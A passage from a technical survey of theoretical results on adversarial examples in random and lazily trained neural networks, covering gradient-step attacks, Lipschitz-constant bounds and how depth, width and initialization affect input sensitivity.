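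For ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues point out that an attacker can use the same direction for almost any input, without knowing the gradient at x. This direction is the sum of all the hidden neurons' weight vectors, each multiplied by its output weight of +1 or −1. The gradient is proportional to the same sum restricted to neurons with open gates. Since about half the gates are open, the cosine between the two directions is about 1/√2, so the universal step needs to be only about 1.4 times as long as a step along the gradient. This is a simple model of the universal perturbations that other researchers had found in trained networks, where one pattern fools a network on many images.

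Their experiments suggest the effect appears at modest sizes. They drew random fully connected networks with one to six hidden layers and searched for the smallest gradient step, up to a fixed limit, that flipped the sign of the output. With one hidden layer, the search succeeded for all 10,000 network-input pairs once d and k were both above 50. The required step size and gradient length stayed roughly constant as d and k varied. Deeper networks also reached 100% success, but at larger d and k.

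### Three steps for networks of fixed depth

Bartlett and colleagues extended the one-step result to any fixed number ℓ of hidden layers. The layers may widen, narrow or stay the same, as long as the smallest width, counting the input dimension d, exceeds a certain power of the logarithm of the largest. It suffices, for example, that every width is polynomial in every other. This also covers hidden layers about as wide as the input, which the two previous theorems had left out. For any fixed nonzero input, with probability at least 1 − δ, one gradient step flips the sign, and the length of the step is at most

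C^ℓ·‖x‖₂·√(log(1/δ)/d)

for some constant C. Take LeCun initialization, as the proof does, and normalize x to length √d again.

**The gradient is large.** At a fixed input, we can replace the gates with independent coin tosses, and with high probability at least a third of the gates in every layer are open. As we work back from the output, each random weight matrix preserves at least half the length of the vector it multiplies, so the gradient has length at least 1/2^(ℓ+1).

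**The output is bounded.** By a similar argument, the gradient has length at most 2^(ℓ+1). The output is the dot product of the gradient with x, and the gradient's direction is random, so the output is at most a constant times 2^ℓ·√(log(1/δ)). Dividing this by the lower bound on the gradient's length gives a distance that grows like 4^ℓ. This growth comes from bounding the output and the gradient separately, since by the cosine formula their actual ratio does not depend on depth.

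**The gradient barely changes nearby.** Let y be any other point in a ball around x. Replacing the gates at x with those at y, one layer at a time from first to last, splits the total change in the gradient into a sum of ℓ terms, one for each layer. The term for layer j combines the network before that layer, the gates in the layer that differ between x and y, and the network after it.

To bound each term, Bartlett and colleagues first show that the ball stays small relative to the signal as it passes through the layers. Few neurons have weighted sums close to zero, so few gates switch. The network after layer j acts as a vector in a random direction, which has little of its length on those few neurons. This argument works when layer j is not much wider than the narrowest layer before it. For much wider layers, they adapt the proof for two-layer networks.

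The bound must again hold for all y at once, which requires a grid. Placing the grid at the narrowest earlier layer, called the bottleneck, keeps the number of grid points down, because the ball's image there has no more dimensions than the layer has neurons, whatever the dimension of the input.

As the widths grow, the change in the gradient tends to zero throughout a ball much larger than the required step. The linear estimate is therefore accurate, and a slightly longer step changes the output's sign.

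This bound on the gradient applies in every direction, so it also covers the sign attack. Since the gradient's ℓ1 norm is about 0.80·√d times its ℓ2 norm, the sign attack reaches the decision boundary when the change per coordinate is about |f(x)|/(0.80·√d·‖∇f(x)‖₂). For a normalized image, this threshold falls as 1/√d. The sign attack's step has an ℓ2 length about 1.25 times that of the shortest gradient step, so it stays well inside the ball. In these networks, the √d growth in first-order vulnerability therefore leads to an actual change in the output's sign.

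However, the proof assumes that the smallest width is at least (C′·ℓ·log d_max)^(240ℓ)·log(1/δ), where d_max is the largest width and C′ is another constant. For one hidden layer and a largest width of 150,528, the first factor alone is about 10^258 even if C′ = 1. No network of practical size meets this condition, so for such networks the evidence comes from the simulations by Bubeck and colleagues.

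### Removing the upper limit on width

The theorems for networks with wide layers still excluded widths exponential in d, so they left open whether extremely wide random networks, which approach a Gaussian process as their width goes to infinity, are more robust. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, proved that extremely wide random networks are not more robust. Their theorem covers fully connected networks of any fixed depth and requires only that d and all the hidden widths tend to infinity, at any relative rates.

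The activation function must be continuous and not constant, and its derivative must exist and be continuous almost everywhere and grow no faster than a polynomial. Almost all activation functions in common use meet these conditions. A single step along the gradient then flips the sign of the network's output with probability approaching 1, while the length of the step becomes negligible compared with that of the input.

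Montanari and Wu avoid the grid by studying only the direction in which the attacker moves. This direction depends on the weights, which complicates the proof. With one hidden layer, though, the gates depend on the first weight matrix only through the hidden neurons' weighted sums at x. The part of the matrix that acts on directions perpendicular to x is independent of those sums, so one can hold the sums fixed and treat that part as freshly drawn.

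The step changes each hidden neuron's weighted sum in three ways: it shrinks the sum slightly, adds a little independent noise, and adds a shift proportional to the neuron's output weight. All three changes tend to zero for each neuron, but the shifts all move the output in the direction the attacker wants, so they add up across neurons to a change of constant size. The total effect of the shrinkage and noise on the output tends to zero. For deeper networks, the proof repeats this reasoning layer by layer.

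The calculation gives an explicit limit. If a positive output f(x) is attacked with a step of s times the gradient, the output becomes

f(x) − s·E[σ′(Z)²],

where σ′ is the derivative of the activation function and Z is a standard Gaussian variable. For the ReLU the expectation is ½, the squared length of the gradient is also close to ½, and f(x) is approximately Gaussian with variance ½. It follows that a step of length L flips the sign with the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies between −L and L. That is 68% for a step of length 1, 95% for length 2 and 99.7% for length 3. On a normalized 224×224 colour image, a step of length 3 is 0.8% of the image's length.

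These percentages hold in the limit of large networks. For finite networks with one hidden layer and an activation with bounded slope, Montanari and Wu also bound the probability of failure. The bound includes terms that shrink only as fast as the fourth roots of 1/d and 1/width.

For activations other than the ReLU, the scale of the input matters. Montanari and Wu give the example of an activation that is zero up to 1 and rises linearly after that. If the input has a very small norm, every hidden neuron stays in the flat region and small perturbations don't change the output.

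### Convolutional networks and rotations

The four proofs above concern fully connected networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) covers convolutional networks with a shorter argument that does not use gradients. It uses isoperimetry, the fact that in some high-dimensional spaces, such as a sphere or the group of rotations SO(c) in c dimensions, almost every point lies close to any set that fills a sizable fraction of the space. If a network's output is positive on one such set and negative on another, almost every point is close to both.

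An input with n positions and c channels at each has dimension d = c·n. Rotating the channel vector at every position by the same rotation has the same effect on the network's output as rotating the first-layer filters in the opposite direction. If those filters are Gaussian, the rotated filters have the same distribution as the original ones. A random network at a fixed input therefore behaves like a fixed network at a randomly rotated copy of that input. By isoperimetry, this copy is probably close to a point where the network's output changes sign, provided that both signs are common among the rotated copies.

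Odd activation functions, such as the hyperbolic tangent, make this easy to guarantee. Without biases, reversing the input reverses the output, so the two signs are equally common. (Daniely assumes that c is even, which makes the reversal a rotation.) Unless the output at x is exactly zero, an adversarial example then exists within

τ·‖X‖_sp / √(c − 2)

with probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−τ²/32). Here X is the input written as a c×n matrix, and its spectral norm ‖X‖_sp is the largest factor by which it stretches a vector. This norm is at most ‖x‖₂ and at least ‖x‖₂/√min(c, n).

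The theorem for odd activations holds for any width and depth after the first layer, and its constants are explicit. A fully connected first layer corresponds to n = 1 and c = d. In that case, the bound guarantees with 90% probability that a 224×224 colour image has an adversarial example within a distance of 2.5% of the image's norm.

For ReLU networks, Daniely has to prove that both signs are common, and he does so for a fixed number of layers. This makes the bound on the distance larger by a logarithmic factor. Width has no upper limit, but the number of channels in the input and in each hidden layer must grow faster than log d, and the channel vectors at all positions must have the same length.

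The result is almost uninformative for an ordinary colour image fed to a convolutional layer, because c is 3. Even if we ignore the requirement that c be even, the probability in the theorem is positive only when τ is above 4.7, and the distance is then at least 2.7 times the length of the image. Negating the image moves it by only twice its length and always flips the sign of the output of a network with odd activations.

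The proof also gives no method for finding the perturbation, as Daniely acknowledges. Montanari and Wu make the same point about isoperimetry in general, which explains why adversarial examples are common but not why a simple gradient step finds them. They expect that deep random networks can have adversarial examples that a gradient step doesn't find. If such a network gives both signs often enough, adversarial examples must exist, but its output may vary too irregularly for a single step to find them.

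### Random labels and fixed depth

The average-gradient theorem gives the mean square of each derivative over random networks. The existence proofs show that, with high probability, the sign of the network's output changes near a given input, and the four proofs for fully connected networks also show how to find the change. Most convolutional image classifiers take three-channel input, so none of the five theorems usefully applies to them. For these classifiers, the prediction of vulnerability at initialization still depends on the average gradient and the assumption that the network is close to linear.

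The theorems for fully connected networks hold for any fixed input, so they apply to photographs as well as to random vectors. But a random network's label for a photograph is arbitrary, so changing the label shows that the network is unstable rather than that it made a mistake. The proofs also require the input to be chosen independently of the weights, and training breaks this independence by fitting the weights to the images. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Later work extends the argument to lazy training, in which the weights of a very wide network stay close to their starting values.

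All four theorems with a gradient-based attack assume a fixed number of layers as the widths grow. Bartlett and colleagues show that some limit on depth is unavoidable for ReLU networks, because a sufficiently deep one can give nearly the same output for every input of a given length. The constants in their result also grow exponentially with the number of layers, so it gives no useful bound when depth grows along with width.

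## What depth does to the gradient at initialization

Papers disagree about how depth affects the sensitivity of random networks, in large part because they study different quantities: the average squared gradient at one input, its variation from one random network to the next, the largest gradient at any input, and the average response to random noise. The exponential constants in the existence proofs might suggest that deep random networks are far more sensitive than shallow ones, while other papers conclude that depth can protect a network.

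### The average squared gradient at one input

Suppose a fully connected ReLU network has L hidden layers, a linear output layer and independent weights of variance c/in-degree, so that c = 2 gives He initialization and c = 1 gives LeCun initialization. In the sum over paths, each of the L + 1 layers of weights contributes a factor of c, each of the L gates contributes ½, and the widths cancel. At any fixed input,

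E[(∂f/∂x_i)²] = c^(L+1) / (2^L·d).

Under He initialization, the mean square of each gradient coordinate is 2/d at every depth. Under LeCun initialization it is 1/(2^L·d), so each hidden layer halves it. The root-mean-square ℓ2 norm of the gradient is therefore √2 under He and 2^(−L/2) under LeCun, which is 0.71 with one hidden layer, 0.03 with ten and 0.001 with twenty.

At a fixed depth, the ℓ1 norm still grows like √d under either rule. But under LeCun initialization, six extra hidden layers would more than offset the sevenfold growth from 32×32 to 224×224 images, so depth looks like a good defence.

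It is no defence in a bias-free network, because the output shrinks along with the gradient. A LeCun weight is a He weight divided by √2, so at every input

f_LeCun(x) = 2^(−(L+1)/2)·f_He(x).

The gradient changes by the same factor, so the estimated distance to a sign change stays the same. As with any rescaling of the weights, the classifications don't change, so the two networks have exactly the same adversarial examples.

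The raw output and the loss do change. In the earlier example, a sign attack on a 224×224 image moved a logit by 1.24, where logits were typically about 1 in size. With twenty hidden layers and LeCun weights, the same attack moves a logit by 0.0012, but the logits are only about 0.001 in size, so the attack changes the decision just as often. The network also gives all classes nearly equal probability and the cross-entropy loss barely moves, so someone who measured only the rise in loss would call the network robust.

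Random biases break the cancellation, because they do not shrink with the weights. Juston, Norris and colleagues (2025), in *1-Lipschitz Network Initialization for Certifiably Robust Classification Applications*, derive how the variance of a layer's weighted sums y depends on that of the layer before. For a layer with n inputs,

Var(y_l) = (n/2)·Var(w)·Var(y_(l−1)) + Var(b).

Under LeCun initialization the factor (n/2)·Var(w) is ½. If every bias has variance ½, the output variance settles at 1 however deep the network is. The average squared gradient still halves at each hidden layer, because adding a constant to a neuron's sum does not affect its slope. The ratio of output to gradient therefore grows like 2^(L/2), and adversarial examples move further away because the output barely depends on the input.

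### Variation between random networks

An average over all random networks may describe few of them well. To see how much they vary, follow the gradient backwards from the output, with coin tosses in place of the gates. Under He initialization with Gaussian weights, a hidden layer of n neurons multiplies the gradient's squared length by

(2/n)·(ε₁g₁² + … + εₙgₙ²),

where each g is a standard Gaussian variable and each ε is 0 or 1 with equal probability. This factor has mean 1 and variance (4/n)·(3/2 − 1/4) = 5/n. The factors of different layers are independent, so their fluctuations accumulate. If S is the squared ℓ2 norm of the logit's gradient and n₁, …, n_L are the hidden widths, then

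E[S²]/E[S]² = (1 + 2/d)·(1 + 5/n₁)⋯(1 + 5/n_L) ≈ exp(5β), where β = 1/n₁ + … + 1/n_L.

Hanin proved that the empirical variance of the gradients is exponential in β, the sum of the reciprocals of the hidden layer widths. When all hidden layers have the same width, β is the ratio of depth to width. A single narrow layer can dominate the sum. Twenty layers of 1,000 neurons give β = 0.02, and adding one layer of ten neurons raises it to 0.12.

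Hanin and Nica studied networks whose depth and width grow together, and found that the size of the gradient follows a log-normal distribution. This is because S is a product of many independent factors, so its logarithm is a sum of many small terms and is close to Gaussian. For the Gaussian weights above, ln S has a variance of about 5β, and its mean is 5β/2 below the logarithm of the mean of S. The table gives the resulting ℓ2 norms as multiples of the root mean square.

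| Hidden layers | Width | Median norm | Range covering 95% of networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.78 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.29 | 0.03 to 2.6 |

When networks are as deep as they are wide, the typical gradient is less than a third of the root mean square, because a few networks with very large gradients raise the average. The ℓ1 norm varies in the same way, since it stays close to 0.80·√d times the ℓ2 norm.

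This variation does not change the estimated distance to a sign change either, because a bias-free network with an unusually small gradient also has an unusually small output. The variation does matter for training, so Hanin asked which combinations of depth and width make gradients explode or vanish at the start of training.

Dirksen and colleagues show that, for a fixed input, this variation stays with high probability within constant factors that do not depend on depth, provided that the width N is at least a constant times L²·ln(eL). Their proof allows each layer a relative error of about 1/L, so that L errors compound to at most a constant factor. A layer of N neurons typically has an error of about 1/√N, so the proof needs N to exceed L². But independent errors partly cancel, and the calculation above suggests that a width well above L already keeps most networks close to the average.

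### The largest gradient at any input

The Lipschitz constant equals the largest gradient norm over all inputs where the gradient exists. Depth might widen the gap between this constant and the gradient norm at a typical image.

Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks*, settled the question for ℓ2 perturbations and one hidden layer: the gap is at most a constant factor. For deeper networks their bounds were far apart. They scale the weights as Dirksen and colleagues do, so their results also need a factor of √(2/d), or roughly 1/√d, to convert them to He initialization. After conversion, the lower bound is a constant and the upper bound is a constant times

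(3√2)^L·√ln(eN/(d + 1)).

With ten hidden layers, (3√2)^L is 1.9 million. The upper bound is so large because the proof treats each layer separately. A large square matrix of Gaussian weights with variance 2/N stretches some vector by a factor of about 2√2, and the proof multiplies a slightly larger factor for every layer. A real signal would grow by that much only if it lay along the most-stretched direction of every matrix and no gate removed any of it. Geuchen and colleagues point to an earlier bound, from work on lazy training, that avoids the exponential factor. But it covers only bias-free networks and requires more than about d⁴L neurons per layer, or some 10¹⁴ for 32×32 colour images.

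Dirksen and colleagues, who include three of the same authors, closed the gap for wide bias-free networks. The October 2026 revision of their paper shows that, in their scaling and up to constant factors, the Lipschitz constant for ℓp perturbations is

- √(d·ln(eL)) for 1 ≤ p < 2,
- d^(1−1/p)·√ln(eL) for p ≥ 2.

Both formulas hold with probability at least 1 − exp(−c·d·ln(eL)), for some constant c > 0. The dependence on depth is now √ln(eL) rather than exponential, and going from one hidden layer to 100 multiplies this factor by only 2.4.

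The next table converts their results to He initialization and compares the Lipschitz constant with the gradient at one fixed input. It omits constant factors.

| Attack | Gradient norm that matters | At one fixed input | Largest over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | √d | √d·√ln(eL) |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | 1 | √ln(eL) |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | √(ln d)/√d | √ln(eL) |

For ℓ∞ attacks, the worst input in the whole input space follows the same √d law as a typical image. For ℓ2 attacks, neither column grows with d, so √d growth again appears only if the attack radius grows with image size.

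The exception is the ℓ1 attack. At a typical input, the gradient is spread over all the coordinates, so even the largest coordinate is small. At the worst input, a single coordinate can be as large as the whole gradient, up to a constant factor. For a 224×224 colour image, this makes worst-case vulnerability to ℓ1 attacks roughly 100 times the typical vulnerability, ignoring constants and depth. With a fixed change per pixel, the worst-case vulnerability grows like d.

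#### Where the logarithm comes from

The depth factor comes from counting inputs. We measure the network's slope in one fixed direction at many inputs of the same length. With the earlier layers held fixed, these slopes are Gaussian because the output weights are Gaussian. The largest of M independent Gaussian variables is about √(2·ln M) times their typical size.

Here, M is the number of inputs whose slopes differ substantially from one another. The slope changes substantially when the input moves by about 1/L of its length, and a sphere in d dimensions has room for roughly L^d points that far apart, so M is roughly L^d. The maximum slope is therefore larger than a typical slope by a factor of order √(ln L^d) = √(d·ln L). Under He initialization, a typical slope in a fixed direction is about 1/√d, so the maximum is of order √(ln L).

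Dirksen and colleagues turn the counting into a proof by comparing the network's outputs at two points, one on either side of each input at a distance of about 1/L. Changing one coordinate gives the lower bound for p < 2, and changing all coordinates equally gives the bound for p ≥ 2. An earlier version of the paper had no logarithm in its lower bound, so the depth factor in the upper bound might have come only from the method of proof. They report that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra suggested these finite differences and drafted the argument, which they then checked and rewrote.

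A deep random network can have a large gradient and yet, as Bartlett and colleagues found, give nearly the same output for all inputs of a given length, because its output rises and falls steeply over the same short distance of about 1/L. In a very wide bias-free ReLU network, the angle between the signals from two inputs shrinks with depth to about 3π/L. After 100 hidden layers, two inputs that started at right angles produce signals only about 5 degrees apart, and their outputs differ by less than a tenth of the typical output. The linear estimate of the distance to a sign change should hold while the required step, about 1/√d of the input's length, is much shorter than 1/L. The depth must therefore be well below √d, which is 388 for a 224×224 colour image.

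#### Width and biases

The theorem requires N to be at least a constant times d·L⁶·ln(eL). Even if that constant were 1, a network with ten hidden layers and 32×32 colour images as input would need about 10¹⁰ neurons per layer. For one hidden layer, the requirement falls to a constant multiple of d, which real networks can meet. The formula for deeper networks describes an idealized limit, and applying it to networks people train is an extrapolation.

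Adding biases from any distribution leaves the lower bounds unchanged. Far from the origin the biases become negligible and the network behaves like its bias-free version, so its Lipschitz constant is at least as large as that version's. The upper bounds become weaker: for biases from a fixed symmetric distribution with a bounded density and tails that fall off at least exponentially, the factor √ln(eL) becomes √L + √ln N. The proof has to cover a ball whose radius grows like 3^L before the biases stop mattering. This takes a number of grid points exponential in L·d, and the square root of that number's logarithm contributes the √L.

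At 50 hidden layers, √L is 7.1 and √ln(eL) is 2.2. Nobody has shown which is closer to the actual value for networks with biases, but both are far from the earlier exponential bound. For a single hidden layer, the upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant for all biases and all p.

### Average response to random noise

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, reach a conclusion that seems to conflict with these results: depth helps robustness under LeCun initialization and hurts it under He initialization. They measure what they call perturbation stability, defined as

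P(f, ε) = E‖∇f(x)ᵀδ‖₂,

where δ is uniformly random in an ℓ2 ball of radius ε and the average runs over inputs, perturbations and starting weights. A higher value means a less stable network, despite the name.

Because δ is random, P is smaller than the effect of the worst perturbation of the same length. For a single output, it is smaller by a factor of about √d, or 28 for MNIST, which has 784 pixels. If the radius stays fixed as images grow, P falls as 1/√d even though the first-order effect of an ℓ2 attack stays constant.

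#### The bounds

Let m be the width, o the number of outputs and K the number of layers of weights, which is one more than the number of hidden layers. For inputs of length 1, Zhu and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, P/ε is at most

√(K³m/d)·e^(−m/K³) + √(o/d)

under He initialization. Under LeCun initialization they multiply this whole expression by (1/√2)^(K−2). The only term that contains K in the He bound disappears when the width is much larger than K³. Their claim that depth hurts under He initialization therefore applies to networks that are not very wide, and it rests on an upper bound, which can grow even if P does not.

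At initialization, we can calculate almost exactly what P should be. For a δ drawn uniformly from the ball, the average squared change in the output is ε²/(d + 2) times the sum of all squared derivatives. Under He initialization, this sum averages 2o at every width and depth, so

P/ε ≤ √(2o/(d + 2)).

This is essentially the second term of Zhu and colleagues' bound alone. For MNIST with ten outputs, ten layers of weights and 1,024 neurons per layer, their bound is about 13 without its unspecified constant, while the direct calculation gives at most 0.16. The starting weights do not produce the depth term. It may be slack in the proof or, because they state their theorem for lazy training, an allowance for changes during training. If anything, depth slightly lowers P in narrow He networks, because the typical gradient falls below its root mean square.

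Under LeCun initialization, the direct calculation gives P/ε ≤ √(o/(d + 2))·(1/√2)^(K−1), which agrees with Zhu and colleagues' exponential factor. But this factor is again the shrinkage of the raw output, which doesn't move any decision boundary in a bias-free network. They acknowledge part of this problem, noting that the signal also fades with depth under LeCun initialization, and describe a trade-off between robustness and ease of training.

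#### Earlier bounds

Two papers from 2021, one by Wu and colleagues and one by Huang and colleagues, concluded that width and depth both damage robustness. Zhu and colleagues convert the bounds from both papers to their own measure for comparison, using weights with variance 2/m in every layer except the last, where the variance is 1/o. The direct calculation for this initialization gives P/ε ≤ 1 at any width and depth. The figures below are for ten layers of weights and ten outputs, and again omit unspecified constants.

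| Result | Bound on P/ε | m = 1,024 | m = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 2^((3K−5)/2)·√m | 185,000 | 741,000 |
| Wu and colleagues | K²·m^(1/3)·√(ln m) + √(mK) | 2,800 | 8,300 |
| Zhu and colleagues | √(K³m/o)·e^(−m/K³) + 1 | 116 | 1.0 |
| Direct calculation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bound of Wu and colleagues also requires m/(ln m)⁶ to be at least K¹², so neither width in the table satisfies its conditions. The bound of Zhu and colleagues is an improvement for very wide networks, where it reaches the right value. At moderate widths, all three bounds grow with depth, although the average at initialization does not.

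#### The MNIST experiments

Zhu and colleagues tested their predictions on fully connected ReLU networks with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers and eleven widths from 16 to 16,384. They trained each network on MNIST for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). Perturbation stability rose with depth under He initialization and fell with depth under LeCun initialization, as their bounds suggest. Stability first rose and then fell with width at all five depths.

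The He result can't come from the starting weights, because the average squared gradient under He initialization doesn't change with depth. If the team measured the networks after training, as the set-up implies, then training made the deeper ones more sensitive. Under LeCun initialization, the deeper networks start with much smaller gradients and probably learn more slowly, which could account for part of their lower sensitivity. In both cases the team measured the raw change in output and didn't compare it to the gap between the logits, so the results don't show how easily an attacker could change the label.

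The rise and fall with width also supports the theory less than it seems to. The first term of the bound peaks at m = K³/2, which is 500 neurons for ten layers but only four for two layers. The narrowest two-layer network in the experiment had 16 neurons, yet perturbation stability still rose with width before it fell. The missing constants could shift the peak, but then the theory does not predict its location.

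#### Very small starting weights

Zhu and colleagues also study non-lazy training, in which the weights change a lot relative to their initial size. They prove that training is non-lazy if the initial weights are small enough, for example when their standard deviation is 1/m² in every layer and the width is much greater than K².

For two-layer networks with one output, they then bound perturbation stability early in training. If the starting weights have standard deviation of order 1/m^c with c ≥ 1.5, and the width m is much larger than the square of the number n of training examples, P/ε is at most of order

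[(√(n·ln m) + n)/m^(c−1)]·[1/√(n³m) + 1/m^(c−0.5)].

The bound falls as the width grows, and faster for larger c. For c = 2 the paper gives a rate of m^(−2.5), but that keeps only the second term in the last bracket. The first term is larger at these widths and gives m^(−1.5), apart from the dependence on n. In the paper's MNIST experiment, two-layer networks with starting weights of standard deviation 1/m² had a much lower P than lazily trained ones, and their P fell steadily with width.

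This is hard to read as protection against attack. With c = 2 and an input of length 1, the initial output is only of order m^(−3.5), so one would expect a small response to noise early in training. The theorem does not compare that response with the size of the output or cover the end of training.

### The price of a guaranteed small gradient

Some designs keep the network's Lipschitz constant for ℓ2 perturbations at or below 1 for any weights. The output of such a 1-Lipschitz network cannot change by more than the ℓ2 length of the perturbation. For example, if the output is 0.5, no perturbation shorter than 0.5 can make it negative.

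Under He initialization, a large, random square weight matrix followed by a ReLU preserves the length of a typical signal, but the matrix alone can stretch a vector by a factor of up to about 2√2. Dividing the matrix by 2√2 lowers this maximum to about 1, but it also cuts the variance of a typical signal by a factor of 8 at each layer.

Juston and colleagues analyse two designs, Almost-Orthogonal Layers and SDP-based Lipschitz Layers, that use a cheaper but stricter rule. Both divide each column of the weight matrix W by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding row of WᵀW. (The second design has extra adjustable parameters, which the paper sets to 1.) For a layer with n inputs and k outputs, and Gaussian weights before the division, the paper finds that the weights afterwards have variance

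1/(k + (n − 1)·A), where A = 2Γ((k + 1)/2)/(√π·Γ(k/2)).

Here Γ is the gamma function, and A is close to √(2k/π) for large k. The original variance of the weights does not appear because the division cancels any change of scale, so starting with larger weights cannot help.

Each layer multiplies the signal's variance by n/2 times this value, a factor that is always less than 1. (The paper gives ½ as the largest possible factor. Its own formula gives π/4 ≈ 0.79, for a layer with one output and many inputs, but the conclusion is the same.) For the 8,192×8,192 matrices in one of the paper's simulations, each layer keeps about 0.7% of the variance, compared with half under LeCun initialization.

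Without biases, the output of a deep network of this type therefore starts close to zero. The guarantee still holds but is almost useless, because it only rules out adversarial perturbations smaller than the output itself. Juston and colleagues show that random biases can bring the output variance back to about 1. However, in simulations with 2,048×2,048 matrices, the gradients shrank on the way back through the layers with or without biases. According to their analysis, no choice of starting weights or biases within these designs prevents this shrinkage. The analysis covers only plain feedforward networks, and they leave skip connections, which the original SDP-based design uses, for later work.

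## Theory of what training keeps and what it removes

The theorems about random weights do not cover trained networks, but researchers have since proved that some trained networks also have large input gradients, for three reasons. If training barely moves the weights, the gradient stays close to its starting value. If the data never vary in some directions, the weights keep their starting values in those directions. Sometimes training itself produces a large gradient. Dirksen and colleagues point out that the key step in such proofs, as in those for random networks, is to show that the gradient at a given input is large.

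### Weights that barely move

Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, study lazy training in a network with m hidden ReLU neurons and inputs of length 1:

f(x) = [a₁·ReLU(w₁·x) + … + a_m·ReLU(w_m·x)] / √m.

Each output weight a is +1 or −1 at random, and each weight vector w starts with d independent standard Gaussian entries. Training changes only the vectors w. The network counts as lazily trained if every w ends within C₀/√m of its starting value, for some constant C₀.

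Such small movements are enough for the network to learn. Moving one weight vector w by C₀/√m changes its neuron's value by at most C₀/√m. If all m neurons move the output in the same direction, their sum divided by √m can change by up to C₀, while the starting output is only about 1 in size. For example, with 784 inputs, 100,000 neurons and C₀ = 10, each weight vector can move by 0.03, about 0.1% of its starting length of 28.

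The theorem fixes an input x and an allowed probability of failure γ. With probability at least 1 − γ over the starting weights, one gradient step of length about 1/√d, up to a constant, flips the sign of the output. This holds at once for every network in the lazy range, provided that the width satisfies

d^2.4 ≤ m ≤ C₄·exp(d^0.24)

for some constant C₄, and is also at least a constant times log(1/γ).

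The proof compares the trained network with the starting one. Training changes the output by at most C₀, so the output stays of constant size. The gradient starts with length about √(d/2), and training can change it in two ways. The movement of the weights adds at most C₀ to its length, a bound that does not grow with d. Gates can also switch, but only in neurons whose weighted sums started within C₀/√m of zero. These neurons are at most a fraction of about C₀/√m of the total, or 3% in the example, and this fraction shrinks as the network widens. The gradient therefore stays of order √d, and it changes little over the short step, as in the earlier proof by Bubeck and colleagues for random networks.

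The theorem concerns ℓ2 perturbations, but lazy training also roughly preserves the gradient's ℓ1 norm. The starting gradient's ℓ1 norm is already about 0.80 of the maximum possible for its ℓ2 norm, so changing the gradient by 10% in ℓ2 norm changes its ℓ1 norm by at most 12.5%. Under the usual scaling of weights and images, the √d growth with input dimension therefore persists through training, and it comes from the starting weights.

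The theorem covers every network in the lazy range, whichever algorithm chose the weights, so even adversarial training, which trains on perturbed inputs, cannot find a robust network there. Wang and colleagues conclude that for any data distribution on the unit sphere, an attacker can cause errors on at least 90% of inputs with perturbations of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. An earlier proof that adversarial training converges in very wide networks assumes that a robust classifier exists close to the starting weights. Wang and colleagues say their result does not contradict that proof but may mean the assumption is wrong. Their result also covers any network that one positive rescaling of the weights would bring into the lazy range.

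The limits on width are hard to meet. For 784 inputs, the lower limit is about 8.8 million neurons, while exp(d^0.24) is only about 140. Unless C₄ is very large, a suitable width exists only when d exceeds about 3 million, the input dimension of a 1,000×1,000 colour image.

#### Experiments on two digits

At practical sizes, the evidence is experimental. Wang and colleagues trained networks to tell zeros from ones in MNIST, at resolutions from 5×5 to 28×28 and with 1,000 to 100,000 hidden neurons. They stopped training if any weight vector left the lazy range, and every network still had a test error below 1%. As the theorem predicts, the gradient's length grew roughly like √d, and the shortest gradient step that flipped the label shrank roughly like 1/√d as a fraction of the input's length. Flipping the label took longer steps when C₀ was larger.

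The team then tried PGD training, a form of adversarial training that finds each perturbed input by several projected gradient steps. After every update, they moved any weight vector outside the lazy range back to its edge. With 1,000 neurons and C₀ = 10, accuracy under attack fell to zero once the perturbation was slightly longer than 5/√d, which is 0.18 for a full-size digit. In a separate test on full-size digits, they fixed the perturbation length at 0.2 and varied the limit on how far the weights could move. When the limit was above about 25/√m, PGD training produced networks that resisted the attack completely.

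They suggest that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime. But a limit of 25/√m fits their definition of that regime with C₀ = 25, so the theorem still applies. It allows a longer perturbation, because training can raise the output by up to 25. The experiment therefore shows that the constant matters at d = 784, but not where the theory stops applying.

#### An upper bound for smooth activations

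A lower bound on the gradient does not limit how much lazy training can increase a network's sensitivity. For deep networks with smooth activation functions, Evangelidis and Krahmer (2026) prove an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant, which compares only inputs within a limited region. The bound does not depend on width and holds both at initialization and throughout lazy training.

Their bound is for the ℓ2 norm. Dirksen and colleagues note that it grows exponentially with depth, so it may be far above the true value for deep networks. It also excludes the ReLU, which is not smooth. Dirksen and colleagues leave extending these methods to trained ReLU networks for future work.

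### Quadratic targets, from the start of training to the end

*On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (Dohmatob and Bietti, 2022) compares lazy and full training on a problem simple enough for exact formulas. The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, data is unlimited, and the target function is a quadratic xᵀBx plus a constant. The paper measures sensitivity as the average squared ℓ2 norm of the network's gradient, divided by the same average for the target function. A value of 1 means that the network is as sensitive as the target.

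For full training, they use hidden neurons that square their weighted sums. Stochastic gradient descent then converges to the best approximation of B by a matrix of rank at most m. If λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d are the eigenvalues of B, and the number of neurons m is at most d, the relative sensitivity is

(λ₁² + … + λ_m²) / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

It is at most 1, and it equals 1 when there are d or more neurons. The formula does not contain the starting weights, so full training removes their effect completely.

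The relative test error is 1 minus this ratio, which the paper describes as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. For quadratic functions, this follows almost by definition, because with Gaussian inputs the average squared gradient of a quadratic function centred at zero is always twice its variance. A network that reproduces half of the target's variance therefore has half of the target's average squared gradient, and is more stable because it has learned less.

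For lazy training, they replace the network with its linear approximation around the starting weights, so the output is the starting function plus a correction linear in the weight changes. They state that the starting function does not change the test error but adds its full squared gradient to that of the trained network.

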